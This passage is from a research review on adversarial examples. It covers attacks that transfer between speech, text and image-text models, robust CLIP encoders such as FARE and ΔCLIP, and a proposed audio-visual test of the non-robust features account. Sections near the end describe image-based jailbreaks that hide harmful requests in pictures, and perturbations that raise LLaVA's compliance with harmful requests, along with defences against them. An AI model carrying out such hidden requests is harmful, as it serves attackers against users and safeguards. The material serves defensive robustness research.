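In the last two rows of the table, attacks made with lightly fine-tuned models worked well on models descended from the same pretrained weights and hardly at all on others. Olivier and colleagues rightly did not count success between models with shared weights as transfer, since it can be misleading.

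### The feature-overlap explanation

Olivier and colleagues explain their results with the features account. High and low frequencies in speech carry much of the same information, so a recogniser needs only some of the predictive patterns, and two recognisers trained only to transcribe may learn different ones. Self-supervised pretraining trains a model to predict the sound itself, so the model should learn more of these patterns and share more of them with other models. An attack meant to produce a whole sentence has to change many features, and it transfers only if the second model uses most of the same ones.

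Two experiments tested whether a more specific target makes transfer harder. In one, CIFAR-10 images were altered so that a ResNet-18's k most probable classes would match a chosen list in order, and the same images were then tried on a ResNet-50. On the ResNet-18, over 95% of the positions matched for every k. On the ResNet-50, the match was above 30% for k = 1 but fell towards the 10% expected from guessing as k grew.

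The other test used a speech attack with an easier goal. Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, differing only in their random seed, and attacked each one to make it add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript. The attack worked on the other four 18% of the time on average, whereas earlier full-sentence attacks on DeepSpeech2 had transferred 0% of the time. The two architectures differ, so the easier goal may not explain the whole difference, but the result shows that attacks can transfer without self-supervised pretraining when the goal is simple.

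Both tests support the claim about specific targets. They don't show that the perturbations that transfer reverse useful features, since a shared flaw would also transfer less often when the attacker needs a more exact result. Olivier and colleagues did not measure whether pretrained models share more features. They present this as a hypothesis because it would be hard to verify.

One of their results seems to conflict with the image experiments in which attacks transferred poorly across learning paradigms. Attacks made with HuBERT scored 56% to 72% on wav2vec 2.0 and Data2Vec models, which have different pretraining objectives. But all of these recognisers were fine-tuned on the same 960 hours of transcribed speech, which may have given them features in common.

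*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that transfer may depend less on how similar the models are than on how well the perturbation withstands small changes. It cites an earlier attack that reached a commercial recogniser after its designers made the perturbation robust to random noise. Olivier and colleagues found that when they turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network, while searching for a perturbation, the attack succeeded faster on the original model but no longer transferred. A failed transfer can therefore mean that the perturbation was overfitted to the original model, even if the two models share many fragile features.

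### Newer speech models

Later studies have found that attacks sometimes transfer and sometimes do not. *DistriBlock* (2023) found that targeted attacks did not transfer between several speech recognisers. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible attacks on models that remove background noise from speech did not transfer between architectures, or even between three versions of the Demucs architecture. Perturbations built against two of the Demucs versions only slightly worsened the third's output. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which audible perturbations did transfer, so transfer may depend on how large the perturbations are allowed to be.

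Untargeted attacks are a fairer test of shared features than targeted ones, because any wrong transcript counts as a success. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a network to produce untargeted perturbations for live speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. In the set-ups without a processing delay, perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% on clean speech to between 9% and 19%, and those made for HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 a rate of 4% to 12%. White noise of the same strength changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the perturbations did more than mask the speech.

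The same approach failed against OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-small. Four variants of the attack left the model within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% error rate on clean speech. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT read the raw sound wave, assign characters frame by frame and learn from unlabelled recordings. Whisper reads a spectrogram, generates its transcript one token at a time and learned from about 680,000 hours of labelled audio. Xie and colleagues think all these differences contribute. Because the differences occur together, the experiment can't show whether Whisper learned different features or just processes sound in a way that blocks the attack.

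Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, made attacks against Whisper-small and tested them on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Attacks that added noise to the sound wave mostly transferred poorly. Changing the internal features of WavLM, another self-supervised speech model, and turning the result back into sound worked better, with word error rates of 40% on HuBERT and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. Ten listeners who transcribed the altered speech had an error rate of only 5.5%.

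This fits the idea that different recognisers depend on common patterns that people do not need. However, WavLM learns in a similar way to the two target models, so features specific to models that learn this way could explain the transfer to them. The attack also transferred to Whisper-large, with an error rate of 53%, but that model belongs to the same family as the one under attack. The perturbation budget was unusual because it allowed a 10% change in the size of WavLM's features but set no limit on the change in the sound wave. A feature that is non-robust to this attack could therefore be robust to a small amount of added noise.

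In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) give more specific evidence about which patterns models share. They made attacks against DeepSpeech2 that also moved the recording's representation in a speech model towards that of a different sentence. Adding this second goal raised the success rate on Whisper-large-v3 from 29.5% to 60%, where success meant that over half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. Representations from the speech model's lower layers, which describe basic sound patterns, worked better than those from its higher layers.

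A louder perturbation can't explain that gain, because the signal-to-noise ratio was 8.8 decibels with and without the addition. But at that ratio the recording has less than eight times the energy of the perturbation, and an automatic quality score was only 1.7 out of 5. The attack may have added audible traces of the other sentence, which would change robust features as well as non-robust ones.

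The feature-overlap explanation assumes that speech contains more predictive patterns than any one recogniser needs. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by cutting each phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "b" in "bird") into three pieces and shuffling them. They report that the result was no longer intelligible speech, but the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 still had a word error rate of 20%, compared with 2% on normal speech. The parts of the recording that contributed most to the model's answer also moved after shuffling. This suggests that several sets of features can each support a correct transcript.

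Deng and colleagues used this finding to design attacks that work on both normal and shuffled speech, and report that transfer between recognisers improved by about 23%. They divide a model's features into transferable ones, which capture something common to a class, and non-transferable ones, which fit one model or recording. This division resembles the one between non-robust features and bugs, but a flaw common to many models would count as a feature, as it would under the transfer-based score for images.

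### Text classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers also transfer, though less is known about why. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes attacks on three models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences for which the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Texts that fooled one model also lowered the accuracy of the other two. Transfer was moderate overall and higher for the sentence pairs. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) found moderate transfer on Yelp reviews when the attacker swapped words for synonyms. Accuracy was lower on these texts than on randomly changed ones, so the choice of words mattered.

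On the features account, an attack may transfer because separately trained classifiers both rely on a fragile word choice, such as "film" over "movie" in the earlier example. There are at least two other explanations. The new word might be so rare in the training data that neither model has learned what it means. Or it might change the meaning of the text, so that the original label is no longer correct and the models are not making a mistake. Such changes in meaning could be a bigger problem for sentence pairs, where changing one word can change whether one sentence follows from the other.

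A more direct test would be to train a new classifier on the altered texts with the attacker's labels, then measure its accuracy on unaltered text. If the texts were positive and negative reviews, the fixed rule would swap their labels. A classifier that learned from the visible meaning would score below 50% on unaltered reviews, while one that learned from the attacker's word choices could score above 50%.

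*Is BERT Really Robust?* includes an experiment that trains a model on adversarial text with the original, correct labels. This is adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore the attacker's changes, so it can't show whether those changes predict anything. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on text with the attacker's labels instead, although such a study would be easy to miss.

### Models that combine images and text

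Transfer between image-text models is hard to interpret because many of them contain the same image encoder. LLaVA, for example, uses the encoder from CLIP. Suppose two models share an encoder e but process its output differently, so that their answers to an image x are

h₁( e(x) ) and h₂( e(x) )

Suppose two models share an image encoder, and an attacker finds a small perturbation that gives a photograph of a dog almost the same encoder output as a photograph of a boat. Both models will respond roughly as if they had seen a boat. One might label the picture "boat" and the other write a caption about the sea. The attack has transferred between two tasks, but only one encoder had to learn the fragile pattern. Fine-tuning the encoder separately for each model might weaken this effect without removing it.

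Shared pretrained weights could have a large effect on transfer. Olivier and colleagues' attacks from lightly fine-tuned models worked much better when the target had the same pretrained weights. If image-text models behave the same way, most of the transfer between two models built on CLIP could come from CLIP itself.

A controlled comparison would test each attack on models with the same encoder, with an encoder of the same design trained separately, and with an encoder trained for a different objective. If an attack worked only on models with the same encoder, that would suggest the shared weights were responsible. Success on a separately trained encoder of the same design would be better evidence that the data led both encoders to the same features, although a flaw in the design could also explain it. The image experiments on learning paradigms suggest that attacks would transfer less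 well to encoders trained for a different objective, even if the training images were the same.

Transfer between models would also not show that they share a joint feature of the image and text. In retrieval, where a model picks the caption that best matches a picture, an attack can succeed just by changing how the encoder represents the picture. Researchers could check this by keeping the perturbed picture and changing the captions. If the model treats a pictured dog as a boat whichever captions it is given, the perturbation probably changed a feature of the image alone.

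## Robust training of image-text models

Many image-text models contain CLIP's image encoder and may be fragile because of it. Researchers can test this by replacing the encoder with a robustly trained one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If attacks work by flipping non-robust features in the encoder, a model with a robust encoder should withstand them better. It should also lose some accuracy on clean images, because non-robust features are useful for prediction.

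This experiment can show where the vulnerability comes from, but not whether non-robust features or adversarial bugs make the encoder fragile, since adversarial training penalises both.

### Robust CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which continues the training of CLIP's image encoder. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding (the list of numbers an encoder outputs) that the original encoder gave the clean image. For an image x, the loss is

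L(x) = max over z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original, which stays fixed. For each image, PGD takes ten steps to find the allowed change that moves the new embedding furthest from the original one. Training then reduces that distance.

The clean image is one of the allowed inputs z, so the loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their original values. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. FARE needs no labels or captions, and its two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

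An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly, using CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with it. The loss includes only ImageNet's classes, so training may distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also depends only on the angle between image and text embeddings, so training can change the length of an image embedding. LLaVA uses image embeddings without normalizing their length, so these changes can disrupt the model.

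They also proved that a small movement of the embedding has a limited effect on CLIP's own classifications. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, the similarity changes by no more than 0.1.

The loss also explains why robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose one number in the original embedding is +1 for one image and −1 for another, and an allowed perturbation can turn each image into the other. The loss pushes the new encoder's output for the first image toward +1, its original value, but also toward −1, because an attacker can turn the second image into the first. The same conflict applies to the second image, so the best compromise is 0 for both, and this number no longer distinguishes the two images even when there is no attack.

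### Scores for captions and answers

Researchers usually test these models on captioning and on visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about a picture. They score captions with CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr counts shared words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare in the captions of other images, so matching "brown pelican" raises the score much more than matching "a man with a". Scores can exceed 100, so they are not percentages.

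Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and attacked the images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. COCO is a set of everyday photographs with captions, and VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs:

| Image encoder | COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2 answers, clean | VQAv2 answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
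| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Both predictions hold in this table. The new encoders made LLaVA much more robust, even though its language model was never trained with them, but they lowered its scores on clean images. FARE reduced those scores less than TeCoA did and gave similar protection.

They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on every image at a budget of 2/255, but it never succeeded with FARE, even at 4/255, the budget used in training. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar attack at 16/255 in *Double Visual Defense*, and it succeeded against FARE 65% of the time.

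*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced parts of the ordinary encoder with the matching parts of FARE or TeCoA, one after another, to find which parts produce the gain. Most of the robustness came from the first layer, which turns the image into tokens, and the attention block that follows it. So the fragility seems to arise early, where the encoder handles fine visual detail. That fits the features account, but a bug could also be in those layers.

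### Adversarial training from the start

FARE starts with a fragile encoder and has to stay close to it. Wang and colleagues' ΔCLIP instead uses adversarial training throughout the image encoder's pretraining. At each step, an attacker perturbs the images so that the model matches them with the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to restore the right matches. The text encoder is trained on clean data beforehand and stays frozen.

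To save computation, Wang and colleagues used small images and two-step attacks for about the first 5.1 billion samples, which made up most of the training. They then moved to larger images and attacks of three and four steps, and raised the attack budget from 4/255 to 8/255 in the last stage. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

They trained one version of LLaVA on this encoder in the ordinary way and another with adversarial instruction tuning. The second version learns to predict the next word of an answer correctly while an attacker changes the image to cause a mistake. The table gives the results from their own tests:

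| LLaVA version | COCO, clean (CIDEr) | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

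ΔCLIP nearly doubled FARE's scores under attack at 4/255 and roughly matched the original CLIP on clean images. But ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other two and learned from more images and richer captions, which may have made up for any clean accuracy it lost by giving up non-robust features. Its clean scores are therefore not clear evidence against the features account. Measuring this loss would require an ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on the same data without attacks, and Wang and colleagues do not report one.

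The comparison between ΔCLIP and FARE has the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone makes an encoder overfit to it. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model, FARE kept 12.7% accuracy under attack and ΔCLIP kept 88.0%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where FARE kept 35.4% and ΔCLIP kept 60.0%. This fits their suspicion, but ΔCLIP's extra data and larger network could also help most with fine distinctions such as car models.

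### Which robust encoders carry over

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared a wider range of encoders, including one the same size as CLIP's. They first looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which encoders would work well in LLaVA. They trained a single linear layer to map each robust encoder's output onto CLIP's embedding of the same image, then used CLIP's text embeddings to classify attacked images. Encoders trained adversarially on images and captions from the web did well, while those trained only on ImageNet labels did poorly.

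The full LLaVA models followed the same order. These are averages over two captioning sets and four question sets, under the strongest attack at 8/255:

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
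| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial pretraining on web images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The paper's headline gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points in question answering are for AdvXLCLIP-L over FARE. Both encoders are the size of the original CLIP, so the gains don't come from a difference in size, but the encoders were trained on different amounts and kinds of data.

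Malik and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over because the adversarial pretraining used text, and that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence about scale is weak because the encoders trained without text also had far less data, and the one they put into LLaVA was smaller. An encoder trained adversarially on web images without captions would separate the effect of text from that of scale, but the comparison doesn't include one.

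A better-controlled comparison comes from AdvXL-H, a larger encoder that went through the same kind of web pretraining and then adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuning lowered its score on clean COCO images from 122.7 to 106.3, and its score under the strongest attack from 57.2 to 43.9. More adversarial training on a narrower dataset therefore made the whole model less robust, which supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about ImageNet.

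### Training around a fragile encoder

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial tuning on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Performance under attack also got worse. The strongest attack had reduced both scores almost to zero even before tuning, so the change is clearer under a weaker attack at 4/255, where the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and question-answering accuracy fell from 14.0% to 8.4%.

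This experiment froze the encoder and trained only the language model and the layer connecting the two. If an attack gives a photograph of a dog the embedding of a boat, the later layers cannot recover the dog. Training them to answer "dog" anyway teaches them to rely less on the embedding, which would also explain the worse performance on clean images.

The result shows that later layers cannot repair a fragile encoder's output. Adversarial training can still work on an ordinary encoder, since FARE starts from CLIP's ordinary weights and makes them more robust. However, Wang and colleagues report that their own attempt at adversarial tuning with plain CLIP also "completely crashed", even though their method lets the encoder change slowly. They give no scores for that attempt.

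With AdvXLCLIP-L, updating the encoder during adversarial tuning lowered the caption score under the strongest attack to 35.1, compared with 43.5 when the encoder stayed frozen. The tuning data were probably too limited to preserve what the encoder had learned in pretraining.

Another experiment by Malik and colleagues bears on whether these attacks use features or bugs. They added random noise to attacked images before giving them to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. This restored the quality of captions and answers to about the level of the robust models and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. The noise also moved the attacked embeddings back towards the clean ones, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

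In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, small random changes to an image undid almost all of the adversarial bugs but few ordinary PGD attacks. By that comparison, many attacks on LLaVA look like bugs. However, the noise may have been strong enough to hide non-robust features too, leaving the model to answer from robust ones. The model still recovered when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but Malik and colleagues say this does not extend to a fully informed attacker.

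### Hard images without an attacker

A model that withstands small perturbations may still fail on unusual photographs. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 image-text models on three kinds of difficult image:

- Misleading writing: photographs of objects carrying the wrong name, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog".
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered photographs that people find easy but that ResNet-50 networks get wrong.
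- Unusual scenes: images of animals from a picture generator, using prompts that an algorithm had refined until the pictures fooled a classifier.

The six robust models in the audit, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. They averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading writing. SigLIP2, a newer family without adversarial training, did best overall. The audit covered classification, marking out objects in an image and answering questions, but it mostly tested fixed encoders with separate components attached, so complete systems might behave differently.

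Jia and colleagues averaged over models within each family, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of robust training. Wang and colleagues' clean scores allow a closer comparison, because FARE starts from the same CLIP encoder:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-A, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% |
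| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% |

Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but at the larger budget it removed two thirds of the accuracy on the hard ones. Narrow training data can't be the only reason, because both FARE encoders were trained on the same images and the one with the larger budget lost more accuracy. With a budget of zero, the loss would start at zero and leave the encoder unchanged.

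The features account predicts this pattern. A larger budget makes more features non-robust, and a model that stops using them should lose the most accuracy on images where its other features aren't enough. But the account doesn't imply that the loss must be this large. ΔCLIP was also trained at 4/255 and above, and it scores 46.1%, about the same as the 46.5% for OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on a different public dataset. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data seem to favour ImageNet-A, so the original CLIP's 70.8% may be an unusually high starting point.

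Jia and colleagues did not test any adversarially pretrained encoders, so their finding applies to fine-tuned ones. Their tests also do not measure non-robust features, because a written label on a cat is a large, visible change, and a model that follows it is relying on text that is easy to read.

### Visual, textual and shared features

All these experiments treat the encoder as a single unit. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, divided CLIP's outputs into individual features. They used methods such as sparse autoencoders to find features that each respond to one recognisable idea. For each feature k, they then calculated how much of its activity came from images, over m matching pairs of image and text:

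R(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ image activation / (image activation + text activation) ]

A feature with an activation of 0.9 for a picture and 0.1 for its caption has a ratio of 0.9 on that pair. Yan and colleagues called a feature visual if its average ratio was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all features, textual if it was more than one standard deviation below, and shared otherwise. Visual features included repeating patterns, textual ones included strong emotion, and shared ones included outdoor scenery.

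They then tested which features carry an attack. The attack was an innocent-looking picture with a harmful request hidden in it, designed to make an image-text model carry out the request. As a defence, they adjusted the picture until a chosen group of its CLIP features matched those of a harmless picture. They adjusted the same number of features each time:

| Features matched to the harmless picture | Attack success |
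|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Random selection | 65% |
| Visual | 50% |
| Shared | 30% |
| Textual | 25% |

Matching the textual features worked best, probably because the harmful content was itself text. The paper does not report the attack's perturbation budget or how many pictures the percentages are based on, so the gap between 25% and 30% may mean little.

Yan and colleagues measured which features held the harmful content of one kind of attack. Their test doesn't measure how robust each feature is, because it doesn't attack each one within a fixed budget. A feature could hold much of the harmful content and still be hard to change with a small perturbation.

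Their shared features also differ from joint features, which need both inputs. A shared feature responds to the same idea in a picture or a text, so CLIP can compute it from either one alone.

### How much comes from the encoder

The FARE experiment gives the clearest evidence that image-text models inherit vulnerability from their image encoders. Replacing only LLaVA's encoder raised its caption score on attacked images from 3.1 to 40.9. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on images made to attack OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP's encoder with a different language model. These images reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 with its original encoder, but it still scored 108.8 with the FARE encoder.

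The choice of encoder also affected attacks that use an image to make the model obey harmful requests. With the original encoder, a perturbation of 16/255 raised the number of harmful requests that LLaVA carried out from 12 to 24 out of 40. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because a better attack might succeed more often.

Even with FARE, attacks at 4/255 lowered the caption score by about 60 points. Some of that loss must come from fragility that remains in the encoder, but the language model may also be too sensitive to small changes in the encoder's output. Malik and colleagues' adversarial tuning supports the second explanation, since it raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% without changing the encoder.

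### Why joint features remain untested

In LLaVA, joint features can form only in the language model, which processes image tokens together with the words of a question. A robust encoder limits how far an attacker can move the image tokens, which protects every later calculation that uses them. In the earlier illustration where the label was the product of two signs, an encoder that kept the fragile audio sign stable would also make the product stable. It would do the same for a sum of two separate features. The gains from robust encoders therefore can't show whether a model relies on fragile joint features.

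The attacks don't show this either, because they change only the image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) comes closer by making CLIP's text encoder robust as well. But it trains the image and text encoders separately, and it notes that an attack optimised on both inputs together, which it doesn't test, might still succeed.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) mentions a 2024 method that extends adversarial fine-tuning to multimodal inputs. Training against attacks on both inputs could make a model more robust to changes in joint features, which combine image and text. But a higher robustness score could also result from the model becoming less sensitive to a fragile image feature and an unrelated fragile text feature.

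## How a direct test on a fused model would work

For single images, the best evidence for the features account is that new networks trained on attacked, mislabelled photographs learned to classify real ones. No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with a fused or image-text model, or to have built a robust dataset for one, though a study of audio-visual models in particular could have been overlooked.

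### Perturbed training data for image-text models

The closest existing work is on unlearnable examples, which are training data that someone has perturbed so that people can still use them but models learn little from them. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) gives the usual objective:

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step finds a perturbation δ that makes the correct label y easy to predict, and the outer step trains the model's parameters θ on the perturbed data. The model can then lower its loss by using the perturbation, without learning much about what the picture shows. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) adapts this method to pairs of images and captions, using CLIP's loss.

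These studies keep the correct labels or captions and are designed to make the trained model fail on clean data, whereas the features experiment assigns wrong labels and tests whether the model succeeds on clean data. A model trained on unlearnable examples could fail because the perturbations are meaningless tags, so its failure doesn't show whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features.

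*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* also found that the standard methods protect image-caption pairs poorly, and suggests this is because each perturbation has to relate to a caption, and captions vary widely from pair to pair. An audio-visual classifier is a better place to start because its fixed list of labels avoids this difficulty.

### The proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below needs a dataset with one label per clip. AudioSet is unsuitable because its clips can have several labels, so relabelling a clip as "the next class" has no clear meaning. The version of Kinetics-Sounds that Li and colleagues used in 2022 has 34 classes, 22,107 training clips and 1,504 validation clips. Sound alone gives low accuracy on this dataset, so researchers should first drop any classes that a sound-only model cannot recognise.

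1. Train an ordinary middle-fusion classifier F on clean clips, each with sound a, video v and label y. This is the source model.
2. Choose a target class t for each clip. In the random version, t is any class with equal probability, including the clip's own. In the fixed version, t is the next class in the list.
3. Use targeted PGD to find perturbations δ and η that minimise L( F(a + δ, v + η), t ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖η‖ ≤ ε_V. Do this three times: changing only the sound, only the video, and both.
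4. Save each perturbed clip with the label t.
5. Train a new model from scratch on each of the six resulting datasets.
6. Test it on clean clips. Record how often it gives the true class, the class that the fixed rule would assign, and any other class.

The new model must not start from pretrained encoders, because these would already contain features learned from clean data. The two models might also share flaws if they started from the same weights.

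Researchers should also fix the length of training in advance. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to build mislabelled datasets, the networks trained on those datasets became less accurate on real photographs as training went on. Picking the point of highest accuracy afterwards would therefore exaggerate the result.

With 34 equally common classes, guessing gives 2.9% accuracy. On 1,504 test clips the standard error of that figure is about 0.4 percentage points, so a score of 5% would be clearly above chance. Comparing two versions of the experiment is harder. If both score around 40%, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could be due to the choice of test clips, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

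Researchers should also run the same procedure on a sound-only and a video-only classifier. If neither reproduces the image result, the dataset may be too small or the attack too weak, and a failure with the fused model would be weak evidence about the effect of fusion.

There is some theoretical reason to expect the method to work. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. An ℓ2 attack on this network's decision boundary adds the perturbation

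ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖ Σ λₖyₖxₖ ‖

where xₖ and yₖ are the training examples and their labels, and the weights λₖ are positive. The perturbation is thus a weighted sum of the training data, which is why a new network can learn the classes from it. Applied to a fused model, where each xₖ is a sound and a video joined together, the formula gives a perturbation whose audio part is made of training sounds and whose video part is made of training videos.

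However, the decision boundary in this theory is linear, so the network's decision depends on the sum of an audio part and a video part. The theory therefore makes no prediction about joint features. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, proves that wide two-layer networks can also learn from perturbations, for any data distribution.

### Why a failure could be ambiguous

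When the attack changes only the sound, the new model also receives an untouched video. Under the fixed rule, every clip of a dog might have the label "cat", so the model can predict the training labels from the clean video and ignore the perturbed sound. *To See is Not to Learn* describes the same problem with protecting only one input, since a model can still learn from the other.

The earlier illustration shows how misleading this can be. Its audio reading has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, and its video reading has mean y and standard deviation 1. Suppose the fixed rule swaps the two labels, and the attacker moves the audio reading by 0.25 towards the new label. For a positive clip, the average audio reading falls from 0.2 to −0.05, so the audio feature is useful but non-robust.

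A new linear model would give the audio a weight of 5 and the video a weight of −1, because the video still indicates the original class. On an average positive clean clip, the audio adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the score and the video subtracts 1, leaving a score of 0. The model is right exactly 50% of the time, the same as guessing, even though the audio contains a fragile feature that predicts the label very well.

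To prevent this, researchers can replace each clean video with one from a randomly chosen clip before training. In the illustration, the video then has no relation to the label, so the new model gives it no weight and accuracy on clean clips rises to 97.7%. Without this replacement, random targets would give an accuracy of 76.0%, because the model could still use the video to estimate the original class and correct the audio reading for it. Researchers should also keep the original pairs, because replacing the video would destroy any joint feature that links it to the perturbed sound.

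*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) provides another check. It adds perturbations to test images, with the perturbation's class either matching the image's true label, differing from it, or chosen at random. A model that follows only the perturbation should score 100%, 0% and 1/K respectively, where K is the number of classes. That paper used perturbations tied to each class, but for the fused test, researchers would use the source model to make a new perturbation for each test clip.

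This check helps explain why a new model scores no better than chance on clean clips. If the added perturbations control its answers, it learned a pattern that doesn't help on clean clips, as we would expect from adversarial bugs. If they have no effect, it probably learned from the clean input or memorised individual clips, and the experiment hasn't tested the features account.

If a new network learned only weakly, the result would also be hard to interpret. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* notes that perturbations may use too few different features for a new network to generalise well, even if those features are real.

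### Re-pairing sound and video

A new model could learn from perturbed clips using only separate features of the sound and the video. To test for joint features, which depend on the particular pairing of sound and video, researchers can take the dataset with both inputs perturbed and pair each sound with the video from another clip that has the same target. Features of the sound alone or the video alone still predict the target after this swap, but joint features do not.

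In the earlier example, the label is the product of an audio sign and a video sign, and the attacker reaches the target by flipping the audio sign. Perturbed clips with the target +1 therefore have two positive signs or two negative signs. A new model trained on these clips can learn the product and classify every clean clip correctly. After re-pairing, half of the clips labelled +1 have opposite signs, so the product no longer predicts the label and accuracy falls to 50%.

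Re-pairing also breaks the natural match between sound and picture. A bark no longer lines up with the dog's mouth movements, and an indoor echo might accompany a picture of a field. The new model might do worse on clean clips only because its training clips were unnatural. To control for this, researchers could re-pair clean clips within each class, train a model on them with the correct labels, and test it on intact clean clips. If re-pairing reduces accuracy by a much larger proportion when the training clips are perturbed than when they are clean, joint features are a likely reason.

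This control needs a dataset where the classes can be recognised without joint features. In the illustration with two signs, re-pairing clean clips also reduces accuracy to 50%, so the comparison is uninformative. If the video also contains a robust reading that always equals the true label, re-paired clean clips give 100% accuracy. With re-paired perturbed clips under the fixed rule, that reading is the only pattern left to learn, and it is always paired with the wrong label, so accuracy on clean clips is 0%. With the original perturbed pairs, the model could learn either the reading or the product, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

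The fixed rule suits this comparison better than random targets do. Under the fixed rule, clips with the same target have the same original class, so re-pairing might combine one dog's bark with a picture of another dog. With random targets, re-pairing might combine a siren with a picture of a frog, and a clean clip with that mismatch has no correct label to use in a control.

Random targets can also change the result when there are no joint features. In the illustration with separate audio and video features, suppose the attacker moves both readings by 0.3 towards a random target. A linear model trained on the original pairs is 81.5% accurate on clean data, while one trained on re-paired clips is 98.5% accurate. Training on the original pairs pushes the model towards a negative weight on the video, because the model can use the video to correct the audio reading for the original class. Under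 the fixed rule, accuracy is 85.7% both before and after re-pairing.

As a further check, if re-pairing harms a late-fusion model that only averages two scores as much as it harms a middle-fusion model, the loss must have another cause.

### Noise and leakage

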